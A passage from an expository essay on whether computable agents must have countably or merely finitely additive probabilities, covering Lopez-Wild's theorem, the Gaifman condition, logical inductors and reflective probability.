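Lopez-Wild uses the theorem to argue about what rationality can require. Some philosophers judge beliefs by the standards of an ideal agent that no one could be, while others adjust the standards to each agent's memory and speed. Lopez-Wild proposes computability as a middle standard, which sets no limits on time or memory but requires only what some program could do. If an agent ought to do only what it can, mere finite additivity cannot be a norm for an agent limited to what a program can do.

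### How the machine receives an event

The theorem is too general as stated. The first section described a counterexample, a probability that assigns 0 to every finite set of numbers and 1 to every set with a finite complement. This probability is merely finitely additive, its algebra is countably generated, and a program can compute its value for any of these sets from a finite description, such as "3 and 8" or "everything except 5".

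The rule remains computable with the descriptions that Lopez-Wild uses. Each description lists sets that lie properly inside the event and sets that properly contain it, and every listed set is finite or has a finite complement. The list always eventually includes either a finite set that contains the event or a set inside the event whose complement is finite, so the machine can wait for one of these to appear.

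The error in the proof concerns which events count as close to each other. Lopez-Wild uses the *order topology*, whose basic regions are "all events that properly contain $B$" and "all events properly inside $B$". But only the set of all numbers properly contains "every number except 1", so it is the only member of a region, and the sets $\{1,\dots,n\}$ never get close to it. Every other set of numbers is isolated in the same way, so every function is continuous, and continuity does not imply countable additivity. The theorem holds for a probability on all sets of numbers if the machine receives the answers about which numbers belong to a set one by one, because growing sets then approach their union.

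Describing each set with a finite program that decides membership does not make the lottery's probabilities computable. For any program $M$, consider the set of all $n$ such that $M$ is still running after $n$ steps. If $M$ runs forever, the set contains every number and has probability 1. If $M$ stops, the set is finite and has probability 0. An algorithm that calculated lottery probabilities from such descriptions would therefore solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm solves it. The explicit descriptions above are easier to use because they show whether a set is finite.

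Lopez-Wild also extends the argument to uncountable spaces, such as the space of infinite binary sequences. The natural way to do this is to describe each Borel event by the finite-history events that lie inside it or contain it, but this gives the event "only finitely many 1s appear" the same description as its complement. Every finite history can continue either way, so neither event has a nonempty finite-history event inside it, and the only finite-history event that contains either one is the whole space. A fair coin gives the first event probability 0 and its complement probability 1, so no machine can compute even the fair coin's probabilities from these descriptions. This approach therefore provides no argument for countable additivity.

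When beliefs have finite descriptions, merely finitely additive ones can be easier to compute than countably additive ones. An infinite table gives an example. The entry in row $i$ and column $t$ is 1 if the $i$th computer program stops at exactly step $t$, and 0 otherwise. An agent can calculate any entry, so it is certain of each one. It also needs a probability, for every $i$, that row $i$ contains a 1. Under countable additivity, this probability must be 1 if the program stops and 0 if it does not, so no program can calculate it for all rows.

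A merely finitely additive agent can give probability 1 to every claim of the form "row $i$ contains a 1". If program $i$ never stops, the agent has a delayed-signal belief about row $i$. Its beliefs are coherent, because any finite set of entries is compatible with a 1 further along each row. A program can calculate the agent's probability for any finite combination of claims by filling in the entries and treating every "row $i$ contains a 1" claim as true. The agent is wrong about every program that runs forever, but it is computable, unlike the countably additive agent with the same beliefs about the entries.

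### The Gaifman condition

"Row $i$ contains a 1" is in effect a statement of arithmetic, since one can code programs and their steps as numbers. Many mathematical claims have a similar form. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, covers infinitely many cases, and a finite calculation can settle each one.

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition on probabilities for such claims. For every property $F$ that the language can express, the *Gaifman condition* requires

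$$P(\text{every number has }F)=\lim_{n\to\infty}P(0,1,\dots,n\text{ all have }F).$$

This condition is countable additivity over the position of the first exception. The first number without $F$ may be 0, 1, 2, and so on, and the condition requires the probabilities of these possibilities to add up to the probability that some number lacks $F$.

An agent that satisfies the condition can still be uncertain about a law governing observations. The learner in the section on laws, for example, gives "every observation is 0" a probability of 1/2. In arithmetic the condition rules out such uncertainty, because the agent can calculate each instance. Suppose an agent satisfies the condition and gives probability 1 to every true statement that a finite calculation can settle, and 0 to every false one. Let "every number has $F$" be a law whose instances can be settled this way. If the law is true, every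 finite set of instances has probability 1, so the law does too. If some number $k$ lacks $F$, any finite set of instances that includes $k$ has probability 0, and so the law has probability 0. The agent is therefore right about every such law, and about every claim that an exception exists.

The same reasoning applies to statements with one more quantifier. "There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2" means that for every $n$ there is such a pair above $n$. The agent is already right about each instance, so the condition makes it right about the whole statement. Every sentence of arithmetic has finitely many quantifiers, so repeating this argument finitely many times shows that the agent gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove this for agents that are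 certain of everything provable in *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

No program can compute these beliefs, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, with sentences coded as numbers. If one did, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not apply to it, which is a contradiction. A formula that defined the agent's probabilities would also define truth, as having probability 1, which Tarski ruled out. Being definable is a much weaker requirement than being computable, since a formula can define which programs stop, although no program can decide this.

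### Putnam's two aims

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an *inductive logic*, a system that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He wanted it to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could calculate. Mercier and colleagues investigate how far these aims conflict.

They begin with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It adds terms for observations to the language of arithmetic, interprets the arithmetic in the ordinary natural numbers, and requires the Gaifman condition. To get around Tarski's theorem, Gaifman and Snir call a probability definable if a formula defines its values for simple combinations of observations, such as "observation 3 is a 1 and observation 5 is a 0". These values determine all the others, and for a fair coin they are easy to calculate. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition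 leaves out the arithmetical statements that made the language rich. The table of programs shows how much it can leave out, because the simple values there are computable but the values they determine are not.

Mercier and colleagues also claim that the Gaifman condition follows from finite additivity once every model contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The delayed-signal belief is a counterexample. If sentences get their probabilities from the ultrafilter construction in the first section, the agent is finitely additive and right about all of arithmetic, but it violates the Gaifman condition for "every observation is 0". Their proof uses a countably additive extension that exists only if the Gaifman condition already holds. Their main conclusion is unaffected, because an agent that is certain of every arithmetical truth conflicts with Tarski's theorem anyway.

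They then weaken the requirements so that the agent only has to be certain of what Peano arithmetic proves, and additive for any two sentences that Peano arithmetic proves incompatible. Some probabilities of this kind are *computable in the limit*. A program can go through all sentences in order, accepting each one until it finds a contradiction with those it accepted earlier, then switching to the sentence's negation. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but no one can tell in general which revision is the last. Averaging several systems of answers gives probabilities between 0 and 1 that evidence can change.

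No program can calculate such probabilities to a known accuracy. If one could, a second program could use it to go through the sentences and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of its choices above zero. The chosen sentences would form a complete and consistent set that includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

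Even a program that printed ever better lower bounds would be too powerful. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound for one gives an upper bound for the other. Mercier and colleagues consider computability in the limit too weak to be useful, because no finite stage of the calculation comes with an error bound.

### Additivity over complete theories

An agent that violates the Gaifman condition can still be countably additive over a different set of possibilities, the complete theories. A *complete theory* is a consistent set of sentences that, for each sentence, contains either it or its negation. If we list all sentences in order, a complete theory becomes an infinite sequence of yes-or-no answers, and each sentence becomes a finite-history event. By the compactness fact from the first section, every finitely additive probability on the sentences has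 exactly one countably additive extension to the Borel sets of complete theories. Mercier and colleagues prove this for arithmetic. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves a corresponding result for a logic that can also quantify over functions.

The Gaifman condition does not follow, because a complete theory can contain "0 has $F$", "1 has $F$", "2 has $F$" and so on, together with "some number lacks $F$". Such a theory describes a structure with additional *non-standard* numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, and the numbers that lack $F$ are among these.

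Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Some complete theory therefore contains its axioms and the claim that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from them. For each ordinary number, the theory also contains the true statement that this number does not code such a proof. An agent certain of this theory has a delayed-signal belief about mathematics, with a contradiction as the signal. The agent's probability over complete theories is still countably additive, because the agent assigns all of it to a single theory.

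In general, let $\ell$ be the limit on the right side of the Gaifman condition. Then $\ell-P(\text{every number has }F)$ is the total probability of the complete theories in which every ordinary number has $F$ but some non-standard number lacks it. These theories have the same role as Stinchcombe's ideal states from the section on preferences.

### A prior that can confirm every law

Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition because they want an agent that can become confident of universal laws. They apply it to everything that the language can name, not just to numbers. In a *separating* model, any two different functions that the language can name differ on some input that it can also name. A probability satisfies the condition exactly when it gives the set of separating models probability 1.

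They prove that an agent can confirm every universal law that has a separating model if and only if its prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that has such a model. An agent confirms a law if the probability it gives the law tends to 1 as it verifies more instances. To construct a suitable prior, they list all the sentences that have separating models, choose one such model for each, and give the $i$th model weight $1/(i(i+1))$.

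As in the section on laws, an agent can confirm a law only if its prior gives that law positive probability. An agent that treats the colours of successive ravens as tosses of a fair coin can never confirm that all ravens are black.

Confirmation also depends on which names the language contains. Suppose that all ravens with ordinary numbers are black and that the only exception has a non-standard number. If the language contains the phrase "the raven that is not black", the exception has a name. The Gaifman condition then applies to this name too, and inspecting ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on no longer covers every name. For this reason, the logic of Hutter and colleagues omits the operator that forms such phrases.

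They call an agent that uses their prior "fictitious" because many of the steps are incomputable. For example, no algorithm decides which sentences have separating models.

### Logical inductors

The agents discussed so far know every consequence of their axioms. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, instead construct a program that starts ignorant of most of these consequences and revises its probabilities as it calculates. It can therefore be unsure of a distant digit of π, which an agent with coherent beliefs would have to know.

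"Logical Induction" treats a program's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the program announces prices, while a separate process slowly lists theorems. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices whose trades on day *n* can be calculated by a program in time polynomial in *n*.

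A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. This is weaker than de Finetti's coherence, under which a bookmaker who knows a logical consequence that the agent has missed can guarantee the agent a loss.

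Garrabrant and colleagues derive many guarantees from this requirement. Prices converge, because if a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The program also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. The limiting prices obey the rules of probability and give every theorem probability 1, so they form a countably additive probability over complete theories.

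The limiting prices are also *non-dogmatic*: a sentence has a limiting price of one dollar only if the axioms prove it, and of zero only if they refute it. They therefore violate the Gaifman condition. For each number, Peano arithmetic proves that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction, so the conjunction of any finite set of these statements has a limiting price of one dollar. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof, which is its own consistency, so that statement has a lower limiting price. The difference is the probability of theories in which only a non-standard number codes a proof of a contradiction. Adding consistency as a new axiom does not restore the condition, because the enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either.

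No trader can profit from this gap. Suppose consistency has a limiting price of 70 cents and a trader buys a share every day. No number of theorems will rule out the truth assignments in which the shares are worthless, so the trader's possible losses grow without limit. De Finetti's limit to finitely many bets protects an agent in a similar way.

If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function $f$, the same program's price on day $n$ for "no proof of a contradiction has at most $f(n)$ symbols" tends to one dollar as $n$ grows. Like the doubter, the program comes to expect no exception within any range it can specify, but it never becomes certain that there are no exceptions at all.

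Garrabrant and colleagues note that no program's beliefs can both be coherent in the limit and approach certainty about every true law whose instances a calculation can check. Their program's beliefs are coherent in the limit, so they do not approach certainty about every such law. The program is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees mostly concern the limit, with poor bounds on how long learning takes.

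### The cost of believing every true law

One could instead give up some coherence so that the program learns every true law of this kind. At a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that this choice has a drawback. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes their result. A $\Pi_1$ statement has the form "for every $x$, $F(x)$", and a $\Pi_2$ statement has the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that $F(x,y)$", where a calculation can check each case of $F$. If a program's probabilities tend to 1 for every true $\Pi_1$ statement and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then its probabilities for some short, true $\Pi_2$ statements have arbitrarily low limits.

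One can see why by constructing a sentence about the program itself. Let $P_s$ be its probabilities on day $s$, and let $G$ be equivalent to

$$\text{for every day }t\text{ there is a later day }s\text{ with }P_s(G)<\tfrac1{100}.$$

Suppose $G$ is false. Then from some day on, $P_s(G)$ is always at least 1/100. This is a true $\Pi_1$ statement, so its probability tends to 1. But it implies that $G$ is false, so by coherence $P_s(G)$ tends to 0, contradicting the bound of 1/100. Hence $G$ is true, its probability falls below 1/100 infinitely often, and its limit is at most 1/100. The same construction works for any smaller positive number.

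For each $t$, a calculation can verify that there is a later day $s$ on which $P_s(G)$ is below 1/100. A program that trusts its calculations becomes certain of each instance, while its probability for $G$ itself stays low. The program satisfies the Gaifman condition for $\Pi_1$ statements but violates it for $\Pi_2$ statements.

Garrabrant and colleagues attribute a related result to Sawin and Demski. No computable process can approximate an ideal set of beliefs that is non-dogmatic, weakly coherent, and gives probability 1 to every true $\Pi_1$ law conditional on all its instances. The prior of Hutter and colleagues meets these conditions, so it has no computable approximation.

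### Probabilities in place of truth

Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining its own truth. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can contain something close to a definition of truth if probabilities replace true and false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

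They add a symbol for the agent's own probabilities to the language and prove that some coherent probability $P$ satisfies a *reflection principle*, which *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* discusses. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\bigl(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\bigr)=1,$$

where $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the number that codes $\varphi$. The agent therefore knows each of its probabilities to any accuracy, though not always exactly.

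The restriction to open intervals avoids paradox. Let $G$ be equivalent to "the probability of $G$ is less than 1". If $P(G)$ were 0.8, the agent would be certain that the probability of $G$ is less than 0.9, and so certain of $G$, which contradicts $P(G)=0.8$. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so $P(G)=1$. By reflection, the agent is then certain, for each $n$, that the probability of $G$ is greater than $1-\tfrac1n$. But because it is certain of $G$, it is also certain that this probability is less than 1.

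This is another delayed-signal belief. Under the Gaifman condition, the agent would have to be certain that the probability of $G$ is greater than $1 - 1/n$ for every $n$ at once, and therefore that it equals 1. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle must therefore violate the Gaifman condition for sentences about its own probabilities.

The theorem guarantees that such a probability exists but gives no program for computing it. Christiano asked whether a formula could define a probability that is reflective about that same formula, and *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up this question. There is also a limit on self-trust. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, no coherent probability that satisfies the reflection principle gives positive probability to the claim that it both is coherent and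 satisfies a version of the principle stated in its own language.

### Which possibilities have to add up

The possibilities in Lopez-Wild's theorem are the numbers someone might have drawn, while those in the results about arithmetic are the numbers that might be the first exception to a law.

| What the agent has beliefs about | Possibilities that have to add up | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
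| All sets of numbers, given by answers about membership | Which number was drawn | Follow countable additivity, but not mere finite additivity |
| Finite sets and their complements, given by explicit descriptions | Which number was drawn | Follow either rule |
| Sentences, with certainty of all theorems of Peano arithmetic | Which complete theory is true | Calculate probabilities only in the limit, with countable additivity guaranteed |
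| The same sentences | Which number is the first exception to a law | Satisfy countable additivity for some laws, but not for all |

The halting problem shows why countable additivity helps a program in the first case and makes it fail in the last. Suppose again that $M$ is a program, and that an agent gives each number $n$ probability $2^{-n}$ of being drawn. The agent can estimate the probability that $M$ is still running after the number of steps drawn without knowing whether $M$ ever stops. It can run $M$ for 20 steps and ignore everything later, with an error of less than one in a million.

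The probability of "$M$ never stops" cannot be approximated in this way. The Gaifman condition gives the statement probability 1 if $M$ runs forever and probability 0 if $M$ ever stops, even at step 10 trillion. Because a late stop changes the probability as much as an early one, no finite calculation can show in general that the remaining cases are negligible.
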